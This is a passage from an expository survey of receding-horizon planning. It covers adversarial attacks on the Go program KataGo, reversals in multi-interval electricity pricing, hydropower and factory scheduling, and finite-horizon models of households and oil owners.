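A critic that is accurate in ordinary use may still be badly wrong in rare states, which an opponent can search for. The Go program KataGo shows how serious this can be. KataGo is a receding-horizon planner. It explores possible continuations, uses a network to estimate its chance of winning from the positions where the search stops, plays one move and searches again. It searches more deeply along promising lines instead of stopping at a fixed horizon. Programmers measure the search effort in visits, roughly the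 number of positions KataGo examines per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to play against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this tactic, a second version learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones, though even amateurs can beat it.

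KataGo lost less often to the second attacker when it searched more, but it still lost most games. Without search, it lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move, it lost 95.7%, although the researchers estimate that this much search makes it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, it lost 72%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was starting a small share of training games from positions resembling the attack, which KataGo's developer had already tried. The retrained networks defended well against the original attacker, but an updated one won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits. Another attacker used a different trick to beat the network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then relied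 on the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from taking stones back.

The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But the final attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and a newly trained one, which used less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 visits. Both attackers still captured rings, using new variations that a human player could handle easily. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. They suspect that training by self-play is responsible. Their results cover networks up to May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

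### Reversals or errors of judgement

The best evidence that these attacks don't exploit KataGo's changes of plan during search is that KataGo also lost every game against them when it played without search. In those games it chose moves directly from its policy network, which had learned to copy the results of earlier searches, so it had no plan to reverse.

The attacker's design also points to errors in evaluation. During search, the attacker predicts KataGo's replies from the policy network alone, without modelling KataGo's search. So it doesn't explicitly predict when further search will change KataGo's plan, as the seller in a money pump would need to. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also works on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker never trained against. Those programs probably make similar errors in evaluating rings.

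KataGo may still reverse its plans during such a game. Suppose its search includes the attacker's next move and finds a good reply, but a new search after that move shows that the ring is lost. KataGo then changes its plan for a position it had already searched, without any new information from outside. This reversal corrects the mistake, and KataGo would do no better by keeping to the old plan.

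Errors like these are probably easier for an outsider to exploit than reversals. The attacker only has to steer the planner into a state that the critic misjudges, and doesn't need a contract or anything to sell. The critic's average accuracy therefore offers little protection. The guarantees for planners with learned critics depend on the largest error in any state, whereas the measurements on TD-MPC2 are averages over the states where episodes begin.

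## Rolling-horizon planning in electricity markets and factories

The grid operators of California and New York use receding-horizon planners to set electricity prices every few minutes. Power stations follow the operator's plan because they expect the planned prices to cover their costs. If the next plan changes those prices, the stations can lose money even though the planner has met its own objective.

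### One binding interval, several advisory ones

A grid operator has to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. Power stations declare their costs, their capacity and how fast they can change their output (their ramp limit). The operator's software finds the cheapest way to meet forecast demand over the next hour or so. Only the first interval of this plan is binding. The outputs and prices for later intervals are advisory, and the software replans a few minutes later. *Curtail Renewables to Enhance Flexibility* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two grid operators as still working this way.

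Looking ahead lets the operator prepare slow power stations for a jump in demand. This matters most in places with a lot of solar power, because other stations have to take over quickly at sunset. Biggar and Hesamzadeh (2022), in the online appendix to *Do We Need to Implement Multi-Interval Real-Time Markets?*, cite 2019 documents in which New York's dispatch looks 55 to 65 minutes ahead and California's up to 65 minutes. A full-day window would allow better preparation but take too long to compute. Zhao, Zheng and Litvinov (2018), in *A Multi-Period Market Design for Markets with Intertemporal Constraints*, point out that it would have 288 five-minute intervals, each with at least tens of thousands of variables, and that the operator needs an answer within five minutes.

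The price for an interval is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour (MWh) in it. All power stations at the same location receive the same price, whatever their own costs.

### A promised price that never arrives

This example takes its two power stations from *Pricing Multi-Interval Dispatch under Uncertainty Part I* (Guo, Chen and Tong, 2021) but assumes exact demand forecasts. The cheap station produces up to 500 MW at $25 per MWh and can change its output freely. The slow station produces at $30 per MWh and can raise its output by at most 50 MW per step. Each step lasts an hour, and the operator looks two steps ahead.

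| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand (MW) | 420 | 590 |
| Cheap station's output | 380 | 500 |
| Slow station's output | 40 | 90 |
| Prices in the plan made at step 1 | $25 | $35 |
| Prices the operator may actually pay | $25 | $30 |

At the second step, the slow station has to supply 90 MW, so it must already be producing 40 MW at the first. The first price is $25, because the cheap station would meet any extra demand. The second price is higher than either station's cost. To supply one more MWh at the second step, the slow station would have to produce one more MWh at both steps, and the cheap station would produce one less at the first. The extra cost is

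$$30 + (30 - 25) = 35.$$

The slow station loses $5 on each of its 40 MWh at the first step, or $200. Under the plan, it would earn $5 on each of 90 MWh at the second step, or $450, so its operator has good reason to follow the plan.

An hour later, with everything as predicted, the operator plans again. The slow station can now reach exactly 90 MW. If demand were one MWh lower, the operator would save $30. If demand were any higher, the two stations could not meet it, because one is at capacity and the other is at its ramp limit. Any price from $30 up to the penalty for a shortage is therefore compatible with the plan. If the software sets the price at $30, the slow station earns nothing at the second step and never recovers its $200.

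Only the price has changed; the planned outputs are the same. The first step's costs are in the past, so they no longer affect the operator's problem. *Pricing in Multi-Interval Real-Time Markets* (Hua, Schiro and colleagues, 2019) traces the incentive problem to treating past losses as sunk costs in this way. A power station that expected the lower price would rather produce nothing at the first step. It could then reach only 50 MW at the second, and the grid would be 40 MW short.

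In the published version, the first run overestimates the next step's demand by 10 MW. The slow station therefore produces 50 MW at the first step, more than it needed to. At the second step it has spare ramping capacity, so $30 is the only possible price, and the station loses $250. Part of that price change is a response to new information.

The price can also be higher than projected. In an example from Biggar and Hesamzadeh, everyone knows that demand will fall from 100 to 60 MW at the sixth step. A station with a cost of $80 per MWh can cut its output by only 10 MW per step. Under the plan, it starts cutting at the third step, when the price is $100, because the projected price at the sixth is only $10. But the actual price at the sixth step is $80. If each step lasts an hour, the station could have earned $1,200 more at those prices by keeping its output at 45 MW until demand fell.

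The range of possible prices for the sixth step widens as that step approaches. At first, the operator could prepare for an extra MWh at the sixth step by having this station produce one more MWh at each of steps three to five, replacing power that costs $100. This would save $20 at each of those steps, so the extra MWh would have a net cost of $20. Each time one of those steps passes, one saving is lost, so the highest possible price rises from $20 to $40, then $60, then $80, while the lowest stays at $10.

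### Compensation and false declarations

Operators compensate power stations for such losses with payments outside the market. Most US operators use make-whole payments, which cover the difference when a station's declared costs exceed its revenue over the day. New England's operator instead pays the lost opportunity cost, the difference between what the station earned and the most it could have earned at the actual prices. The slow station would receive $200 under either rule.

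Both payments depend on costs that the station declares. Guo and colleagues add a small station to their example, with a true cost of $28 per MWh. Under lost-opportunity compensation, its expected profit is higher if it declares $29. Its expected market earnings are the same either way, so the whole gain comes from compensation.

A power station may also gain by lying about its ramp limit. Suppose the slow station can really raise its output by 100 MW per step. If it admits this, the operator leaves it idle at the first step and pays it $30 at the second, so it makes no profit. If it declares a limit of 50 MW and the operator honours the original prices, it makes $250. Customers then pay $2,950 more, most of which goes to the cheap station. If the operator doesn't pay the promised price, a station that really is slow would instead gain by claiming to be fast, because the operator would not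 ask it to run at a loss.

Battery owners have similar incentives, and grid operators find it difficult to audit a battery's true costs. *Pricing Energy Storage in Real-time Market* (Chen, Tong and Guo, 2021) simulated a battery under 500 demand patterns. When the owner was compensated for lost opportunities, they made more money on average by overstating the battery's discharging cost by one cent, or by bidding one cent too little for charging power.

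These results come from small models in which each participant takes prices as given. They show that participants have an incentive to exploit the system, but not that anyone has done so. Regulators have alleged exploitation of compensation payments in real markets. In 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million to settle allegations by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that it had designed bids in California and the Midwest to collect excessive payments outside the market. The company neither admitted nor denied the violations. The case did not involve advisory prices that failed to arrive, so it does not show that anyone profited from a planner's reversals.

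The market meets several of the conditions for a money pump, since its rules are public and the operator repeats the trade every few minutes. The money would come from electricity customers, who have no say in how far ahead the operator plans.

### Are straight-line costs to blame?

Biggar and Hesamzadeh argue that looking ahead does not in itself cause the inconsistency. In the examples so far, each station's cost per MWh is constant, so a range of prices can fit the same plan. If costs per MWh rose smoothly with output, or customers bought a little less as the price rose, only one price would fit. Later runs with accurate forecasts would then repeat the first plan's prices, by Bellman's principle. Biggar and Hesamzadeh consider smooth demand realistic because a grid serves many different customers.

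They illustrate this with two stations whose costs rise with output. The price is forecast to climb from $80 to $94.17 before a drop in demand, fall to $49.17 and then recover to $63.33. Every later run gives the same prices.

However, the proof assumes that every run plans to the same end date, while the operators' windows move forward. Suppose two stations each have a marginal cost that starts at zero and rises by $1 for every extra MW. One of them can change its output by only 10 MW per step. Demand will be 40, 80 and 28 MW, and the operator plans two steps at a time. The first run plans 35 MW from the slow station at the second step, at a price of $45. The second run also covers the drop in demand at the third step, so it lowers the slow station's planned output to 32 MW and raises the price to $48. The output and price change even though costs rise smoothly and the forecasts are perfect.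 A first run covering all three steps would have planned a price of $48.67, and later runs to the same end date would have kept it.

Cho and Papavasiliou (2022), in *Pricing Under Uncertainty in Multi-Interval Real-Time Markets*, note that one proposed remedy, when used with a moving window, can leave power stations with a reason to deviate from the plan even when costs are strongly convex. They distinguish this from the ambiguity that linear costs create, so strongly convex costs remove that ambiguity but not the inconsistency caused by the moving window.

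Biggar and Hesamzadeh would rather have the operator plan one interval at a time and let power stations prepare for later ones themselves. A station that expected a high price in an hour would offer power cheaply now to be ready for it. They show that this is efficient if stations forecast prices well and can't influence them. Zhao and colleagues, who work for New England's grid operator, argue that solar power has made it harder for stations to predict which intervals will matter.

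### Prices that account for earlier losses

Hogan (2021) proposes in *Electricity Market Design* that any pricing method should, at a minimum, keep prices the same if the forecasts don't change. One of his earlier proposals meets this requirement when the end date is fixed. It calculates prices separately from outputs and includes past intervals, valuing past output at the prices the operator has already paid. In the two-station example, the cost of another MWh at the second step would again include the slow station's $5 loss at the first, so the price stays at $35.

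The method also helps when the forecast is wrong by 10 MW. The slow station then loses $250 at the first step and makes $450 at the second. Its total profit is $200, only $50 less than the most it could have earned at those prices.

Hua and colleagues developed an alternative that carries forward the cost of earlier ramp limits instead of earlier prices. With a fixed end date and perfect foresight, both methods give power stations the right incentives. In moving-window tests on a system based on New England's, the newer method required lower compensation payments than Hogan's method or the operators' current pricing.

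Cho and Papavasiliou also compared the current method and Hogan's with their own, which calculates prices from many randomly drawn forecasts of wind power. They simulated a New England system with 76 generators and a one-hour window, 500 times for each level of wind power. Lost opportunity costs were highest with the current method, lower with Hogan's and lowest with their own, which did about as well as a version of Hogan's given the actual future demand. They note that even perfect forecasts may not reduce these costs to zero, because the window covers an hour while stations' losses are calculated over a day.

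In a smaller example with three generators, the expected lost opportunity cost was 275 with current pricing, 132.5 with Hogan's method and 117.5 with the proposed method. Current pricing required no make-whole payments, because it happened to set prices high enough to cover every generator's costs. Hogan's method required 17.5 and the proposed method 13.75. Low make-whole payments can therefore be misleading if customers are paying too much in the market.

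The proposal from Zhao and colleagues comes closest to adding a critic. The day-ahead market covers a full 24 hours, so the operator can use it to calculate what using a battery's charge or a station's ramping capacity now will cost later in the day. The short real-time planner includes these costs in its prices and uses the day-ahead schedule as a guide. With perfect forecasts, this gives efficient outputs and prices that give stations an incentive to produce those outputs. If conditions differ a lot from the forecast, the operator has to recalculate the long plan, just as a critic would need retraining.

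Guo and colleagues prove that in many cases no single price for all stations can remove the need for lost-opportunity payments. Suppose two stations with different costs are both producing below capacity, and neither is near a ramp limit. Each station's assigned output maximizes its profit only if the price equals its own cost, and one price can't equal both. In most of their simulations based on New England, this happened in at least 99% of demand patterns.

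They suggest giving each station its own price. The slow station would get $30 at the first step instead of $25, so it would never have to rely on a promise. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a battery paid this way gained nothing by misstating its costs. Hogan leaves this approach out of his comparison because he thinks it would create new opportunities for manipulation.

### Draining Brazil's reservoirs

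A reservoir operator can release water for free, but using it today may mean burning expensive fuel later. The operator therefore needs a value for the water left at the end of each planning window. Brazil, which gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower, calculates this value with a long-range model. Designers have to simplify the grid to keep such a model solvable, and the simplifications can make plans inconsistent.

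Suppose an operator must supply 100 units of electricity in each of two months and has enough water to generate 120 units over the two months. A cheap plant supplies power at $20 per unit, but its line can carry only 30 units a month. A second plant can supply 10 units a month at $50 each, and any further power costs $300 per unit. The long-range model omits the line's limit, so in the model the cheap plant can deliver 50 units a month.

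In the first month, the operator takes 30 units from the cheap plant and 70 from the reservoir, because its model predicts that the cheap plant will deliver 50 units next month and the remaining water will cover the rest. In the second month, the line still carries only 30 units, so the operator has to run the second plant and buy 10 units at $300. The total cost is $4,700 instead of the planned $1,600. An operator whose model included the line would have run the second plant in both months and paid $2,200.

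The operator knew about the line from the start, so it learned nothing between the two months. It valued water by assuming future decisions that it could not carry out. TD-MPC's critic similarly evaluates a nominal policy that the planner won't follow. A longer horizon would not fix the problem if the model still left out the line.

Brigatto, Street and Valladão measured the cost of such mismatches in *Assessing the Cost of Time-Inconsistent Operation Policies in Hydrothermal Power Systems* (2017). They studied planning models that simplify transmission lines or the rules for handling equipment failures. Both simplifications could drain reservoirs unexpectedly and cause spikes in electricity prices.

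### Nervous factory schedules

Factories also plan over a moving window, and their schedules can change so often that suppliers and workers struggle to keep up. Production planners call this nervousness, and it can happen even when demand is constant.

Suppose a factory sells 10 units a week. Starting a batch costs $85, and storing a unit from one week to the next costs $1. The cheapest long-run schedule is to make 40 units every four weeks, at an average cost of $36.25 a week. But the factory replans every week, looking six weeks ahead and giving no value to stock left at the end, so every plan finishes with an empty warehouse. The first plan is to make 30 units now and 30 in week 4.

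| Plan made in | Batch planned for week 4 |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | 30 |
| Week 2 | 40 |
| Week 3 | 50 |
| Week 4 | 30 |

The planned batch grows because each new window adds a week of demand, and making a few more units is cheaper than starting another batch. In week 4, the window is long enough for two batches of 30, so the factory makes 30 and the cycle begins again. The factory's average cost is $38.33 a week, 6% above the minimum. A supplier who prepared materials for 50 units in week 3 might lose much more.

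The factory could carry out all six weeks of its schedule before replanning. Its suppliers would then know what to expect, but the factory would still make batches of 30 at the same average cost.

Putting the right value on leftover stock fixes both problems. Each week's supply in the warehouse saves the factory an average week's cost, minus the cost of storing it until it sells. One week's supply is worth $36.25 and two weeks' supply $62.50. With these values, the first plan is to make 40 units now and 40 in week 5, leaving 20 in stock when the window ends. Later plans have the same schedule.

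In *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* (2001), Fisher, Ramdas and Zheng proposed assigning a value to the inventory left at the end of the planning window. Under several demand patterns, their method outperformed the Wagner–Whitin algorithm, which finds the cheapest schedule for a fixed window, in their tests with moving windows.

The value placed on leftover stock doesn't have to be exact to keep costs down. If the factory in the example set it 10% too low, it would still make 40 units every four weeks. The plan made in week 4 would call for a batch of 50 in week 5, but in week 5 the factory would go back to 40.

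## Economic models of people who plan a few steps ahead

Economists who model households as receding-horizon planners have to infer the horizon that best matches data on spending and prices, because households rarely write their plans down. A factory keeps its schedules on file, so anyone can compare this week's plan with last week's.

### Saving for a future beyond the plan

In *Resource Prices and Planning Horizons*, Spiro (2014) credits Goldman's *Optimal Growth and Continual Planning Revision* (1968) with first formalising a planner who keeps updating a finite plan. Planners in growth theory, like Dawid's, divide output between consumption and investment.

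Suppose capital $k$ produces an output of $k^{1/3}$ and wears out after one step. The planner values consumption by its logarithm and discounts by 0.9 per step. The best policy is to save 30% of output forever. A planner that looks $H$ steps ahead and gives no value to leftover capital saves a share

$$s_H = \frac{a + a^2 + \dots + a^{H-1}}{1 + a + \dots + a^{H-1}}, \qquad a = 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.3.$$

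| Horizon | Saves now | Plans to save at the next step | Long-run capital, as a share of the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 23.1% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 steps | 28.1% | 23.1% | 90% |
| 5 steps | 29.8% | 29.4% | 99% |

Every plan uses up the capital by its last step, but replanning keeps postponing that step. The actual path approaches the optimal one as the horizon grows. It does so quickly here because each further step has only 0.3 times the weight of the one before, compared with 0.81 for the cake-eater. According to Spiro, later work by Kaganovich and by Spulber also found that rolling plans come close to the optimum in models of capital accumulation.

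Spiro points out that such planners are easy to mistake for impatient ones. In this example, someone who plans over an infinite future with a discount of 0.69 saves exactly the same 23.1% at every step, but never reverses a plan. An observer could not tell the two apart from data on saving alone.

### Households that plan like chess programs

Standard models of monetary policy assume that households and firms plan for every contingency over an infinite future. Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, instead models their decision-making on the design of chess and Go programs such as AlphaGo. His households are receding-horizon planners with a value function learned from experience.

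At quarter $t$, a household chooses its spending $C$ to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+k} \beta^{\tau-t}\, u(C_\tau) \;+\; \beta^{k+1}\, v(B_{t+k+1}),$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction from spending, $\beta$ the discount per quarter, and $B$ the household's financial wealth after inflation. A household with $k=0$ plans only the current quarter, so its horizon is $H=k+1$. Firms set prices in a similar way.

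The value function $v$ depends only on wealth. A household can learn from experience roughly how useful savings are, but not how useful they would be under a policy that no central bank has tried. If a central bank announces such a policy, the household can account for it within its planning window, where it reasons about particular events.

The household cannot predict its own replanning without looking past its horizon, which is the difficulty Cohen and Elliott pointed out. Instead, it assumes that everyone, itself included, will look $k-1$ quarters ahead next quarter, $k-2$ the quarter after, and so on. This keeps its reasoning within the horizon, but the assumption is wrong because everyone will again look $k$ quarters ahead next quarter.

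The value function changes as the household gains experience:

$$v_{t+1}(B) = \gamma\, v^{\text{est}}_t(B) + (1-\gamma)\, v_t(B).$$

Here $v^{\text{est}}_t(B)$ is the score of the best plan that starts this quarter with wealth $B$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. The household can calculate this score for amounts of wealth it has never had. As in the method of Efroni and colleagues, it uses the same search to choose an action and to compute the value used to train the critic.

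### Promises longer than the planning window

If nothing disturbs the economy and households learned their value function under the current policy, they behave exactly like fully rational planners. They also do so after a temporary policy change that ends within their planning window. When short-lived shocks recur often, their behavior is still close to that of rational planners if the central bank raises interest rates by more than any rise in inflation. Distant events then have little effect on today's choices, so the length of the horizon matters less.

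Households that plan a few steps ahead differ most from fully rational households when a central bank promises low interest rates for a long time. Lower rates raise spending, which raises inflation. Expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, which raises spending in earlier quarters too. If households are fully rational, each quarter added to the promise strengthens these effects.

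The table shows the immediate rise in output when the bank promises to hold its annual interest rate one percentage point below normal. It uses Woodford's equations with illustrative numbers: a quarterly discount factor of 0.99, spending that rises 1% when the quarterly real rate falls by one percentage point, and quarterly inflation that rises 0.1 percentage points when output rises 1%.

| Length of the promise | Fully rational households | Households planning four quarters ($k=3$) |
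|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 4 quarters | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 8 quarters | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 12 quarters | 16.7% | 1.3% |

The rational model predicts implausibly large effects, which economists call the forward guidance puzzle. The model with short-sighted households avoids it because those households ignore the part of the promise beyond their planning window.

The households also change their plans. Under the bank's 12-quarter promise, they plan to spend 0.85% more than normal in the second quarter but actually spend 1.3% more, even though the bank has announced nothing new. Their incomes are higher than they predicted, but only because everyone else's planning window has also moved forward.

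If the low rate is permanent, the old value function becomes a poor guide, and learning increases the departure from rational behaviour. Households start to value extra savings less, so they spend more, which raises inflation further. Woodford finds that inflation then keeps rising until the bank gives up the policy. This contradicts a "neo-Fisherian" argument that a permanently low interest rate must eventually bring low inflation. The model has a steady state with low inflation, but the economy moves away from it.

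In the cake example, repeatedly updating the critic led to the optimum. Woodford's households have no such guarantee, because what each one learns depends on how much the others spend, and the others are learning too.

### Horizons estimated from US data

In *Short-term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, López-Salido, Gust and Herbst (2021) fitted Woodford's model to quarterly US output growth, inflation and interest rates from 1966 to 2007. They let horizons vary across the population, with a share $(1-\rho)\rho^k$ of households and firms looking $k$ quarters past the current one.

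In the basic version, $\rho$ is about 0.5, so 50% of households and firms plan only for the current quarter, 25% plan through the next quarter, and less than 0.5% plan two years or more ahead. In the best-fitting version, $\rho$ is 0.46 and the learning speed $\gamma$ is 0.11. At that speed, a household would take about six quarters to close half the gap between its old value function and a fixed new estimate. When households and firms can learn at different speeds, the estimates of $\gamma$ are 0.06 for households and 0.31 for firms, and $\rho$ rises to 0.69.

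López-Salido and colleagues compare models by averaging the probability of the data under each model over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand, then taking the logarithm. A higher score is better, and a difference of one point means that the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the higher-scoring model.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully rational planners | −753.6 |
| Rational planners with spending habits and prices tied to past inflation | −731.0 |
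| Angeletos and Lian's behavioural model, which weakens the effect of expectations | −729.2 |
| Finite horizons, basic version | −725.7 |
| The habit model with a weaker response to expected inflation | −714.8 |
| Finite horizons, central bank treats trends separately | −714.6 |
| Rational planners with trends added from outside | −712.5 |
| Finite horizons, everyone looks one quarter past the current one | −710.6 |

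Finite-horizon models clearly do better than the plain rational model. The basic version leads the unmodified habit model by only five points and Angeletos and Lian's model by only four. The best mixed-horizon version has a larger lead, but most of it comes from a different assumption, that the central bank responds more strongly to lasting changes in inflation than to brief ones. The habit model also does as well as that version once its households respond less to expected inflation, although no theory supports this change.

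The estimated model also does well on evidence that the researchers did not use to fit it. Its trend inflation fell in the early 1980s and levelled off in the 1990s, as did long-run inflation forecasts in surveys. When the central bank lowers its inflation target by one point, inflation falls by only about 0.3 points in the first year. The output loss is about two percentage points for each point of lower inflation, close to an earlier estimate of 1.8 for the disinflation of the early 1980s. In the plain rational model, inflation falls by the full point at once and output barely changes.

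This is good evidence that short planning and slow value learning can reproduce the sluggishness of the whole economy, but much weaker evidence that people reverse their plans. The half of the population with $k=0$ has no explicit plan for next quarter to reverse. If everyone planned that way, the model would score −718.1, still well ahead of the unmodified habit model. Slow learning about what lies beyond the planning window therefore seems to explain much of the fit. To test for reversals, researchers would need to ask households what they intend to spend, then check whether those households changed their minds when events went as they expected.

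### Oil owners who ignore scarcity

In the standard theory of exhaustible resources, an owner can sell a barrel of oil now and bank the money, or leave it in the ground. The profit on the last barrel sold must rise at the rate of interest, because otherwise all owners would prefer the same option. Spiro notes that real resource prices mostly fell or stayed level during the twentieth century, with no clear link to interest rates. He shows that a rolling horizon could explain this pattern.

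Suppose owners have 1,000 barrels of oil, and the profit on the last barrel sold each year is \$10 minus \$1 for every barrel sold that year. Any barrel beyond the tenth in a year would lose money. If the owners always plan 40 years ahead and place no value on leftover oil, they can profitably sell only 400 barrels within their plan, so they have no reason to save any. They sell ten a year for about 60 years. When fewer than 400 barrels remain, they can no longer plan to sell ten every year, so sales start to fall and the price rises.

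For the first few decades, these owners sell ten barrels a year at a constant price, exactly as they planned. The reversals begin only once the oil is scarce enough to affect their plans. From then on, each new plan lowers the planned sales and raises the expected price.

Giving leftover oil a fixed value can cause reversals much earlier. If the owners expect \$5 for each barrel left at the end, and the interest rate is 5%, they sell 9.3 barrels this year and plan to cut sales to 5.2 by the last year of the plan. They plan to cut sales because the expected payment counts for more as it gets closer, but each new plan pushes the payment back by a year, so they keep selling 9.3. The owners are more consistent with a terminal value of zero, even though that value is clearly wrong.

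Ignoring scarcity costs little at first. With the same numbers, an owner with an infinite horizon would sell 9.97 barrels in the first year and about 9.5 in the sixtieth. In Spiro's simulations, a 35-year horizon reduced welfare by less than 2%. A single farsighted owner among short-sighted ones usually gained only 0.5% to 5% under realistic settings, because the extra profit came so late. Owners would therefore have little incentive to plan further ahead until scarcity was close.

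Spiro then fitted a fuller model to the oil market from 1949 to 2009. A horizon of 38 years fit best. With a horizon of 40 years, the model reproduced the slow fall in the real oil price after the Second World War and the steep rise after 1998, but not the price shocks of the 1970s. With an infinite horizon, the model's price began to rise about 40 years too early.

The date of the turn only weakly supports the theory, because Spiro chose the horizon to match the same prices. Shortening the horizon to 30 years would delay the turn by about a decade. The model also implied that the price would keep rising, though Spiro allowed that new technology or discoveries could make scarcity irrelevant again. Instead, the price fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2015, as American shale oil added to supply.

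Scandinavian officials in charge of state-owned resources told Spiro that the distant future was too uncertain to include in a business plan. Oil company representatives told him that they only started projects they expected to be profitable within 15 to 20 years. Both accounts support a finite horizon, but 15 to 20 years is too short to fit the oil price. In Spiro's model, owners with a horizon under 30 years would have ignored scarcity throughout the period, and the price would not have turned upwards in 1998.
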